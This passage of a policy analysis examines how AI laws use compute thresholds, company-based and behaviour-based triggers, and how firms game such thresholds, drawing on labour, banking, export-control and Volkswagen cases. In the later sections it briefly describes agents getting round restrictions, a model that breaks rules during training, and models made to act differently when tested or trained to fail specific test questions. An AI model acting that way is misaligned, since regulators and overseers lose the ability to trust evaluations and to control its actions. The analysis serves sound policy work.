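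"All AI companies" is a much wider group than SB 53 covers. If the legislature takes the phrase literally, a three-person start-up would need independent testing at every stage, and the state would lose an easy first filter. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying a few simple standards to every company and reserving continuous testing for large developers.

The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a pact on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to set up internal teams to monitor the safety of their models and to hire outside auditors by the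 end of the year. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that control standards and board reviews are due in January.

This is entity-based oversight in its simplest form, because a company comes under the Accord by signing it. Nobody has to count operations or wait for an incident, but a seventh company with an equally powerful model would have no obligations under it. Even the signatories risk little, because Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the Accord has no penalties for missing the December deadline. That could change, since the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

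### Which layer governs?

Lawmakers who combine triggers must decide how many a model has to meet. Suppose three triggers each catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones, independently of one another. If meeting any one trigger is enough, the law catches 99% of dangerous models but flags 27% of harmless ones. If a model must meet all three, the law catches 51% of dangerous models and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Real triggers overlap, so the contrast would be smaller. A sensible compromise is to attach light duties to any single trigger and heavy ones to a combination, but that makes the law longer and harder to follow.

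Unlike large companies, small ones often can't afford the lawyers this requires. Mehta warns that heavy compliance costs can protect the biggest developers from competition. Complexity also takes up the time of technically skilled public officials, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider one of the scarcest resources in AI regulation. Every layer that lets an official raise or lower a company's duties gives that official more power. Mehta also warns of retaliation against companies that have fallen out of political favour, and suggests court review and laws that expire unless legislators renew them. The same precautions would suit California's proposed shutdown power.

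Different auditors may also assess different layers. By 2028, one developer could have an auditor under the Accord, another under Illinois law and a third under whatever California enacts. If one auditor found a model's safeguards adequate and another did not, the company would naturally cite the first. A new California law, AB 1405, has begun to regulate auditors' independence, but a common standard for auditors would not settle which auditor's finding counts.

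Even a single regulator would face disputes. Heron's developer might argue that the tests put the model in level 2, and that the accounting firm caused the incident by leaving a password where an agent could find it. The developer might also replace Heron with a successor trained on Heron's answers using fewer than 10^26 operations. If the incident record belonged to the model, the successor would start with a clean record. If it belonged to the company, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach suggests, the successor would start under closer watch, even if the developer had fixed the fault. A layered law would have to settle these questions in its text. It could, for instance, apply the strictest level until the regulator rules, and carry an incident over to any successor until the developer shows that the cause is gone.

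## Do thresholds catch the right models as technology changes?

A layered law depends on its first layer to pick out the models worth testing. In the EU and three American states, that layer is a fixed threshold of training compute, which two trends make less reliable. Developers keep increasing the size of their largest training runs, so more models pass the threshold each year. They also get more capability out of each operation, so models below the threshold keep getting stronger.

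### Counting the models above the line

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, had identified 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold. It thought another 22 were probably below the threshold but could not confidently rule them out. The count is worldwide, whether or not the models are sold in Europe, and treats a model and its fine-tuned versions as one.

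Many developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch often had to infer it from a model's test scores. For models whose compute it already knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The same method put Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the true figure could be on either side of the EU's threshold of 10^25.

The first model that Epoch AI placed above the American threshold of 10^26 was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 10 such models by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch thought the total could range from 10 to 80 by 2027 and from about 60 to more than 500 by 2030, depending on investment and how many companies compete. It counted only "notable" models, such as those that set records or attract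 many users.

The count grows this fast because the largest training run grows much faster than the number of models. In Epoch's middle scenario, the largest run becomes 4.6 times bigger each year, and other models grow with it in roughly the pattern seen since 2010. A threshold set at the size of the largest run would equal 22% of the largest run a year later, about 5% after two years and 1% after three. Epoch expects 10^26 to be an average size for a notable model by 2030.

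Any model above 10^26 is also above 10^25, so the EU's class could be even larger. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August. If companies offered 200 covered models in Europe, there would be five or six models per staff member.

Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, thinks the threshold of 10^26 operations covers too much, because legislators meant to cover a handful of models and are on course to cover a couple of hundred. However, Epoch points out that models at any fixed level of compute become more capable as methods improve, so a typical model trained with 10^26 operations in 2030 should be able to do more than Grok-3 could. All 200 models belong under the law if lawmakers chose 10^26 because they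 thought the abilities of models trained with that much compute were dangerous, but most do not if lawmakers wanted to watch the newest models because nobody yet knows what those can do.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that under American chemicals law, a company needs a licence to make a new chemical, meaning one that is not on the Environmental Protection Agency's list of known substances. An AI law built this way would stop covering a kind of model once officials understood it. The workload might be manageable, since in Epoch's middle scenario only 11 notable models in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. But the law would need a way to keep covering models that officials understood and knew to be dangerous.

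### How models get stronger below the line

Better training methods and cleaner data let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) gives the early example of Llama-3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with more than 20 times as many parameters. Cohere builds language models, so it has an interest in the argument, but Epoch also expects this trend to continue. Epoch cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. After two years at the slower rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using 3.1 × 10^25. After two years at the faster rate, 3.6 × 10^24 would be enough, which is below the EU's threshold as well.

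Distillation saves compute by training a small model on a large one's answers. Suppose a company has spent 2 × 10^26 operations training a model with 400 billion parameters. Generating a trillion tokens of answers with that model takes about 8 × 10^23 operations, at two operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on five trillion tokens, including those answers, takes another 9 × 10^23. The total of 1.7 × 10^24 is less than a fifth of the EU's threshold, even though the EU counts the computation used to generate the training data. If the law also counted the large model's own training, the total would exceed 2 × 10^26. Epoch considers it an open question whether to count that training.

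A developer can also shrink a finished model. Maldonado mentions quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely, and pruning, which removes parameters that contribute little. The smaller model keeps much of the original's ability and can run on cheaper machines.

Reinforcement learning is a different case, because the EU and the states do count it. It still makes the threshold less reliable, because it has recently added more ability per operation than pre-training did. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that developers once used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything after it. Around September 2024, new ways of training models to reason let them cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million while later training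 stays at $2 million. If operations fell in proportion to cost, a model that once needed 10^26 operations would need about 1.1 × 10^25. Epoch calls the tenfold figure rough, and it varies with the test.

OpenAI's GPT-5 shows the effect at the frontier. Released in August 2025, it beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding, and according to Epoch very likely took less compute to train. Every earlier GPT model had taken much more than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pre-training to continue the trend. Epoch thinks OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and found it quicker to do more reinforcement learning on a smaller model. Over the same period, OpenAI's projected annual spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion. A trigger based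 on company spending would have detected growth while the compute used in the flagship model's final training run fell.

This way of saving compute may not last. Epoch cites an estimate that reinforcement learning is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, its cost in the illustration would rise from $2 million to $20 million after four months, matching pre-training, and to $200 million after eight. Each further gain would then add noticeably to the total compute and would begin to count towards the threshold. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5.

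Training-compute thresholds don't count the computation a model uses to answer questions. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a piece of software in 5% of its attempts. If it makes 50 independent attempts and can check each one, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If it uses 100 billion parameters and writes 20,000 tokens per attempt, all 50 attempts take about 2 × 10^17 operations, one fifty-millionth of the EU's threshold. The gain depends on recognising a right answer, which is often easy in hacking and much harder in tasks such as designing a biological virus.

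*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked order and British plans, and found that none imposes duties based on the computation used to run a model. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in one that tries repeatedly or reasons for longer. Tools and memory can also add abilities after training. Ansari still considers training compute a useful first screen, but wants regulators to look at models in use as well. Of twenty ways to do this, such as monitoring requests, fifteen already have commercial technology behind them. None would be adequate against a skilled government that ran the models itself.

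OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, combined several of these gains. Ball and Ramakrishnan cited it as a strong model below the American threshold, and Epoch thinks that it and its successors, o3-mini and o4-mini, were probably below the EU's threshold too.

Larger models fell below the American threshold as well. According to Epoch, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. Epoch estimates GPT-4's compute at 2.1 × 10^25, so these models used less than about 6.3 × 10^25. Had the state laws applied in mid-2025, they would have missed most of the best models then available, unless Epoch's estimates are far too low. The EU's threshold caught those models, but it also caught GPT-4, which was by then more than two years old.

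Smaller models soon catch up with the largest ones. Epoch AI expects that frontier capabilities will probably be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year, through open models that run on a personal computer. This weakens the case for using a threshold as a barrier. It gives some support to using one as an early warning, because officials can use tests on this year's largest models to estimate what next year's small ones will be able to do.

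### Two repairs from the same bill

California's vetoed SB 1047 had provisions meant to address both trends, but never in the same draft. The May 2024 draft also covered models trained with less compute if they could match the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The final draft exempted models that cost $100 million or less to train. Epoch's figures give some idea of how well each provision would have worked as technology changed.

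Suppose that a run of 10^26 operations costs $150 million today, and that a dollar buys 30% more computation each year, as in Epoch's middle projection. After two years the same run costs $89 million, so it falls below the final draft's $100 million condition and is no longer covered. After five years, $100 million buys about 2.5 × 10^26 operations, which becomes the draft's effective threshold. Over the same five years, the largest run would grow about 2,000-fold if the 4.6-fold annual trend held. Epoch expects more than 100 models above 10^27 by 2030, and the cost condition would exempt hardly any of them. It would have exempted some cheap models near the threshold, but it would not have reduced the number of covered models by much.

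The May draft's coverage would have expanded far more. If algorithms improve at the rates Epoch cites, the compute needed to match a 10^26 model from 2024 would fall to between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^22 operations in five years. In May 2025, Epoch already knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23. The draft might therefore have ended up covering hundreds of models, some from university laboratories. That would be welcome if the abilities of a 10^26 model from 2024 were dangerous in themselves, but few people who have used such a model since are likely to think they are.

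The table applies four laws or drafts to invented models two years into this example.

| Model | SB 1047, May 2024 | SB 1047, final | SB 53 | EU presumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled model, 1.7 × 10^24, as able as a 2024 model with 10^26 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Efficient model, 3 × 10^25, equally able | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Ordinary model, 1.1 × 10^26, cost $98 million | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
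| Largest model of its day, 5 × 10^27 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

All four agree only about the largest model. Raising the threshold doesn't resolve the disagreement about the others, because it exempts the efficient model along with the ordinary one. SB 1047's first draft avoided that choice by testing performance, but developers had to judge what a model "could reasonably be expected" to achieve on common benchmarks. That gave up much of the certainty people wanted from a compute threshold.

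### Who can change the number

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which amends or adds to non-essential parts of an existing law. Maldonado notes that the AI Act names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the threshold.

By July 2025 the Commission was under pressure to use this power. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a way for developers to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief governments that September and preferred to keep the matter out of its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules.

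Epoch estimated the training compute of Mistral Large 2, from the French company Mistral, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so even a modest increase in the threshold would have excluded it. Raising the threshold to the American figure of 10^26 would have excluded 23 of the 25 models on Epoch's list that had a numerical estimate, including GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were among the newest.

In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The same note gave lower priority to the criteria for designating a model as posing systemic risk, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. This is awkward because if the Commission raised the threshold, it would need designation more, to cover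 strong models that no longer met it.

Two months later the Commission still had not committed to changing the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to and tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the coming months. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, saw a conflict between keeping the rules current and predictable. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October. But in September Ansari still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force, and no delegated act appears to have changed it by December.

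The old number does less damage in Europe than it would in a law with a conclusive threshold. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, so the legal test rises with the frontier even while the presumption stays the same. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations falls further behind each year, which strengthens its developer's case for an exemption. But officials must consider each developer's arguments separately, whereas raising the number could remove the presumption for many models at once.

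American federal agencies would have a harder time. Until 2024, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. A court now follows the agency's reading only if the agency persuades it or Congress gave the agency the power to decide.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the difference with electric motors. Congress had set rules for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the Department of Energy defined these as motors between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower wasn't small. They lost in 2011 because the statute was ambiguous and the department's definition was reasonable. Today a court might decide for itself which definition fits the statute better.

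Suppose Congress passed a law worded like the May 2024 draft of SB 1047, and an agency announced that 3 × 10^25 operations had become equivalent to the 10^26 of 2024. A developer that had trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations could sue. If the law didn't clearly allow the agency to set new figures, the developer might win even though the agency's estimate was sensible. An agency that foresaw the lawsuit might keep the old figure.

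Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting in *Loper Bright*, warned that courts would now play a commanding role in deciding what rules constrain AI. *Legal Considerations* argues that this is somewhat overstated, because Congress can still explicitly tell an agency to define a term and update the definition. Congress would need to word this carefully, since permission to adjust a compute figure may not let the agency switch to a different measure if, for instance, most new ability starts to come from computation after training.

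Giving an agency very broad authority also carries a legal risk. Under the "major questions" doctrine, which the Supreme Court named in a 2022 case about power-plant emissions, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for a decision of great economic or political importance. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical agency that has used a compute threshold for ten years and then adds a capability test to cover a new, cheaply trained kind of system. A court hostile to regulation could rule that Congress had never clearly authorised such a large extension. Some commentators also expect the Court to tighten its limits on how much lawmaking power Congress can delegate, though it has struck down statutes on that ground only twice, both times in 1935.

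Even an agency with clear authority usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments and answer them, which takes several months to several years. White House review of important rules typically adds several months. If the process took two years, the largest training run would grow about 21-fold in that time at Epoch's rate. The agency would do better to propose a formula or a schedule of rising figures than a single number that would be outdated when it took effect. Congress could also shorten the process or set a deadline, but the public would then have less chance to point out mistakes.

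### Does judging behaviour avoid the problem?

Behaviour-based standards have an advantage as technology changes. A ban on breaking into other people's computers does not go out of date when training gets cheaper. It applies equally to a distilled model on a laptop and to one trained with 10^27 operations, and nobody has to forecast how many of either there will be.

Under rules based on observed behaviour, someone still has to decide what counts as bad behaviour, and the answer changes with technology. A few years ago, software that logged in to a payroll system with a manager's password would have looked like an intruder. An agent may now do the same thing because the manager asked it to. The act is wrong if the agent lacks permission, but an activity log may not record whether permission was given. Legal definitions of incidents can become outdated as quickly as compute thresholds. The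 EU's definition of a serious incident, for example, was written for finished products and did not fit general-purpose models.

Growing use also creates more incidents to assess, even if agents behave no worse. Suppose that agents get round a restriction in one task in a million. At 10 million tasks a year, that makes ten incidents, and at 10 billion it makes 10,000. If an official needs half a day to assess each report, 10,000 reports would occupy about 23 people full-time, nearly two-thirds of the EU's evaluation unit. The regulator would then want a cut-off, such as a minimum amount of damage or a rate of incidents per million tasks, and would have to revise it as agents spread into new work.

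Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, criticises the EU's term "systemic risk" on similar grounds, arguing that it builds uncertainty into the law instead of resolving it. The words "serious", "unauthorised" and "deceptive" could do the same in a law about behaviour. Legislators who set a compute threshold make one disputable choice in public, and it applies to everyone until they change it. A standard leaves a developer's staff to make many smaller choices about what to report, mostly out of public view, and officials see only what the staff report.

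Small choices are easier to correct, however. A regulator that misjudges one incident can judge the next one better, without waiting for a legislature or a delegated act. Thousands of incidents would also provide enough cases to make a standard's meaning clear, which a dozen model releases a year cannot do. Officials would have to publish their decisions and reasons for those cases to help anyone outside the regulator's office.

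## How firms game thresholds and behaviour-based standards

Better training methods can leave a capable model below a compute threshold without anyone trying to avoid the law, but some companies will also try to avoid it. Economists have measured how companies respond to thresholds in employment law and banking, and that evidence is much better than any yet available about AI developers.

### Why a firm stops at 49 employees

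Suppose a law imposes duties on every firm with 50 or more employees, and complying costs €40,000 a year whatever the firm's size. Each employee a firm has work for adds €5,000 a year to its profit. A firm with work for 55 people would gain €30,000 by growing from 49 to 55 but pay €40,000 to comply, so it does better to stay at 49. A firm with work for 60 people would gain €55,000, so it should grow. The break-even size is 57, where the eight extra employees add exactly €40,000.

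Owners therefore avoid sizes from 50 to 56, and the firms that would have been that size cluster at 49. Economists call this bunching. Normally the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases, so researchers can detect bunching by looking for a spike just below the threshold and a gap just above it.

Researchers can also use the gap to estimate what the rule costs. If they knew that each employee added €5,000 and saw firms reappear at 57, they could work out the €40,000 cost without asking owners. This is useful because companies have a motive to exaggerate. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, used bunching to estimate the cost of American bank regulation and found it substantial, but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates.

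### What French employers did, and what they declared

In France, a firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council to represent staff, form a health and safety committee, share profits with employees and take on several other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax records covering about 2.2 million French firms a year from 1995 to 2007. They built a model in which better managers run bigger firms and each owner weighs growth against the cost of the duties, then fitted it mainly to data on manufacturers.

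In the records, the number of firms spiked at 49 employees, followed by a gap that closed at about 59. Even beyond the gap there were fewer firms than the smooth curve predicted, which suggested that the duties also made each additional worker more expensive. The researchers estimated that this cost was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. At 49 employees, 12% of firms stayed exactly the same size for two years running, compared with 4% at 47 and 2% at 52.

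Firms below the threshold also expanded in other ways. Annual hours per worker rose from about 1,650 to 1,710 just before the threshold, and investment per worker jumped too. A developer near a compute threshold has similar options, such as buying better data or using more computation when the model answers.

Garicano and colleagues estimated that the French rules cost the country 3.4% of its GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. For both figures, they assumed that firms above the line obeyed the law, but a later study casts doubt on that. Employers had reported the headcounts themselves on tax forms. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) rebuilt each firm's headcount from payroll records, using the same definition as the tax form, and the spike disappeared.

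The share of firms declaring too few employees on their tax forms rose from about 50% to 70% around the 50-employee threshold. Firms with 50 employees tended to leave out one person, firms with 51 left out two, and so on, a pattern that careless counting can't explain. A wrong headcount on the tax form brought no tax penalty, whereas errors in the payroll records could bring heavy fines. But the false number still affected worker representation. The share of firms with a works council, or trying to elect one, jumped from about 25% to 60% once the *declared* size passed 49, although the law used a different count.

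Garicano and colleagues had considered cheating and doubted that it mattered much. They argued that employers had no reason to falsify hours or investment, and that France employed 2,190 inspectors. The changes in hours and investment suggest that some firms really did limit their growth. But the payroll records are better evidence about headcount, and they suggest that much of the bunching existed only in the reported figures. A compute threshold that relied on developers' own figures could fail in the same way, with developers reporting that models were below the threshold when they were above it.

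### American banks below $10 billion

A bank's assets are harder to misstate than a headcount on a tax form, because examiners inspect the books. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, imposed extra regulation on banks above certain sizes. A bank that reached $10 billion in assets came under a new consumer regulator and a cap on its debit-card fees. After four quarters at that size, it also faced a yearly test of how well it would withstand a recession.

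Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, used an event study, a method that usually tracks how share prices respond to news. The results implied that banks above the thresholds would face greater net costs. The paper also found that banks just below the thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly and charged companies more to borrow.

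*Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), an article on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, measures this bunching using every quarterly report from banks with between $9 billion and $11 billion in assets. Before the Act, 48% of the reports showed assets below $10 billion, and afterwards 77% did. There was no such shift between $7 billion and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion, so a general slowdown in banking is an unlikely explanation. The rate at which banks just below the line crossed it and stayed above it for a year also fell, from 15% to 7%.

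Dhasmana (2026), in *Regulatory Thresholds and the Supply of Small Business Credit*, formally tested for bunching at $10 billion and found none from 2006 to 2009 but strong bunching from 2012 to 2019. Dhasmana also found that banks above the line responded to the Act by charging small businesses more and giving them smaller, shorter loans. But Bouwman and colleagues had found higher rates just below the thresholds, so the evidence that banks avoid the rule is clearer than the evidence on who pays for it.

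Whether bunching means a threshold has failed depends on what firms give up to stay below it. Liberty Street Economics points out that very large banks can endanger the whole financial system, so a rule that discourages growth may do some good, at least at thresholds well above $10 billion. Similarly, a developer that settles for a weaker model to avoid extra duties may have made the public safer.

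### Chips designed to fit the export rules

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia could avoid the rule by reducing either one. Its A800 kept the processing performance of the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) notes that Nvidia and Intel released cut-down chips within months of the rule.

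CSET describes these designs as legal, but US officials concluded that such chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Chinese buyers had therefore lost little of the capability the rule was meant to deny them.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, removed data-exchange speed from the test. It kept the limit on performance and added one on performance density, which is performance divided by the chip's area. Export Compliance Daily reported that the new rule restricted any chip with a total performance score of at least 4,800, and chips scoring as low as 1,600 if their density was high. Without the density limit, a buyer could have matched a restricted chip by combining three small ones. BIS also required exporters to notify it about certain chips just below the limits, so officials could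 see which chips were accumulating in that range.

Rhodium Group read the revision as a warning to chip companies against designing for the Chinese market, because later rules would cover those chips too. Nvidia still designed another chip for China, the H20. Its total performance score was about 2,370, just under the 2,400 at which a lower tier of the new rule began for chips of its density. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 as well.

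Nvidia also designed around the revised rule, but the resulting chip, the H20, was much less useful for training. It had less than a fifth of the processing performance of the H800, which Nvidia had designed to fit the 2022 rule. The H20's fast memory still made it useful for running finished models.

This case is the closest of the three to AI development, because a few expert companies with a lot of money at stake faced a technical limit. BIS took about a year to respond to the first workaround, even though it could rewrite the rule itself, which California's officials could not do.

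### Volkswagen's diesel engines

Limits on car exhaust are rules about behaviour because they restrict what a car emits, not how powerful its engine is. For decades, officials checked compliance in a laboratory, where a car on rollers followed a published sequence of speeds.

Volkswagen wrote software that recognised an emissions test from signals such as speed and steering wheel position. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

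In a 2014 study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in a laboratory. The third car, from a different manufacturer, generally met the limit. The US government publicly accused Volkswagen in September 2015, and the company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had software that could detect a laboratory test and reduce emissions during it.

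The EU had begun preparing road tests before the scandal, and from September 2017 new car models had to pass one. Cars could at first emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and later 1.5 times, partly because portable instruments are less precise. Traffic and weather make a road test harder to recognise than a fixed laboratory sequence, but manufacturers can still design for the test's permitted range of temperatures and altitudes.

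An AI developer could copy Volkswagen's method quite easily. If it knew which accounts belonged to a government testing body, it could give them a more cautious version of its model. Meta did something milder in April 2025, when it entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, specially tuned for conversation, in a public ranking based on users' votes. That version came second, while the downloadable version later ranked far lower. Meta had labelled its entry experimental, and no legal duty depended on the result.

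The researchers who exposed Volkswagen needed only instruments and some cars that anyone could buy. Outsiders can similarly check a released model by using it through ordinary accounts and comparing its behaviour with the official results. They cannot do this with a model that a developer uses only internally, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

### Fewer incidents on paper

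Companies can also avoid rules triggered by incidents by not looking for incidents. Suppose thorough monitoring costs a developer $2 million a year and finds ten reportable incidents, each costing $1 million in investigation and lost business, for a total of $12 million. If the developer doesn't monitor, outsiders have a 5% chance of discovering each incident, and the developer pays a penalty for each one they discover. The expected number of penalties is 0.5, so not monitoring is cheaper unless each penalty exceeds $24 million. California's SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation.

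Developers do have other reasons to look for misbehaviour. A model that gets away with breaking rules during training may learn to break more of them, and a scandal hurts a company more than a fine does. OpenAI searched billions of past runs before it found the Medicare breach, and a company that only wanted to avoid reports would be unlikely to do that. But the incentive not to look will be strongest at companies with less reputation to lose, and officials will hear least from them.

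A company can also look carefully for incidents but define them narrowly. If only "unauthorised" access counts, staff can decide that a user's broad instruction authorised whatever the agent did. If the regulator tracks incidents per million tasks, a company with ten incidents in a million can halve its rate by counting another million trivial tasks, such as finishing a user's sentence. None of this requires a false statement, so it is harder to punish than what the French employers did.

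### What goes into a compute count?

Developers have similar room for choice when they add up training compute. Suppose a developer trained a model in the stages below:

| Stage | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 8.0 × 10^25 | 8.0 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.2 × 10^25 | 9.2 × 10^25 |
| Generating artificial training data | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.02 × 10^26 |
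| Earlier run, abandoned after a fault | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.17 × 10^26 |

The first two stages clearly count under the American state laws and leave the model below the 10^26 threshold. The model passes it only if one of the other two stages also counts. The EU counts the data generation, but the state laws don't mention it. A developer could argue that generating the data was a separate activity, or could use another company's model to generate it.

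Restarts are awkward for a different reason, which is that people counting honestly could disagree about how much of the 1.5 × 10^25 to include. If engineers resumed training from a saved copy, the training before that copy shaped the finished model and arguably belongs to the original run. The training they discarded did not shape the model, though the engineers may have learned from it how to avoid the fault.

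The developer also chooses when to do later training. It could release the model at 9.2 × 10^25 and add another 10^25 of reinforcement learning six months later. The state laws would cover the model from then on, but the developer would have avoided the duties at the original release. Companies can also time their revenue to stay under a threshold. A company heading for $503 million in sales could delay some December invoices until January, and perhaps put off writing a safety plan for a year.

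The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* describes asset thresholds in banking as objective and transparent, but it also warns of "cliff" effects where a rule depends on a single number. Detailed accounting standards help make measures of bank assets objective, and training compute has no comparable standards yet. A regulator could remove much of the ambiguity by publishing a rule for counting compute, with worked examples.

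### Has any AI developer stayed below a line on purpose?

There appears to be no published case of an AI developer deliberately keeping a model below a legal compute threshold. Mehta warns that fixed thresholds invite this behaviour, but bases the warning on banking. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI attributes this to better returns from reinforcement learning, and the state laws were not yet in force.

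Bunching would be almost impossible to see, so the lack of evidence for it is not very reassuring. Liberty Street Economics could not tell whether banks were avoiding Dodd-Frank's $50 billion threshold, because only a handful were near it. Few AI models are close to 10^26 operations either. If a developer doesn't publish its figures, Epoch's average error of a factor of 2.2 could make a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations look like anything from 4 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

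Developers planning training runs just above a compute threshold should be the most likely to game it, because they lose little by staying under. A company about to train a model with 10^27 operations will not cut the run by nine-tenths, to 10^26, to avoid publishing a report, but a mid-sized company planning 1.1 × 10^26 might well cut its run slightly. If the last tenth of that run would add $2 million in profit and the duties cost $3 million, the company comes out $1 million ahead by stopping short. Gaming should also increase as duties get heavier, for instance once Illinois begins requiring yearly audits.

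### When a lower score means less danger

A company can also fall below a capability threshold by doing what policymakers hoped it would do. Suppose a developer wants to limit misuse of its next model and removes material about cyberattacks from the training data. The model then scores 81% on a hacking test instead of the 90.5% it would otherwise have scored.

If a law imposed extra duties on any model that scored 85% or more on that test, the change would put the model below the threshold. It would be unfair to call this evasion if the model also became worse at real attacks. But if the developer trained the model to fail the test's specific questions, the score would fall and the model would be just as dangerous. A regulator can tell the two cases apart by giving the model tasks the developer has never seen.

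Even a real reduction can be modest. If the developer's previous model scored 33%, the removal takes away only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models (9.5 of 57.5 percentage points). The reduction also may not last. If the developer makes the model's weights public, anyone with enough skill and computing power can try to train the missing knowledge back in. A regulator should therefore test a model with public weights after someone has made a serious attempt to restore what the developer removed.

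The same question applies to compute. A developer that stops a training run early and accepts a weaker model reduces the risk along with the compute count. A developer can also reach the same ability with fewer operations, which lowers the count without lowering the risk, though it may do so simply to save money.

### Making gaming harder

Legislators can reduce the reward for staying just below a threshold by increasing duties gradually, as Kolber's idea of smooth laws suggests. For the firm with 49 employees, the law could replace the single €40,000 cost with duties costing €4,000 for each employee above 49, up to €40,000 at 59. Each employee from the 50th to the 59th would bring in €5,000 and add €4,000 in duties, leaving €1,000 of extra profit, so the owner would have no reason to stop hiring at 49.

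In 2019 American bank regulators tried smaller steps, replacing the single category for banks above $50 billion with categories starting at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (Cleveland Fed, 2026) found that after the change, bunching below $50 billion shrank and banks crossed that line about twice as often as before. New bunching appeared below $100 billion and, more weakly, below $250 billion.

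The new thresholds are a better test of gradual duties than the change at $50 billion, which shows little because regulators removed that threshold altogether. A bank reaching $100 billion faces entirely new requirements, while one reaching $250 billion mostly faces stricter versions of rules it already follows. The smaller step at $250 billion produced less bunching. However, the numbers of banks are small, and pandemic deposits were swelling balance sheets at the time. In AI, hours of outside testing could increase smoothly with compute, but a duty to publish a safety plan would still start at a particular point.

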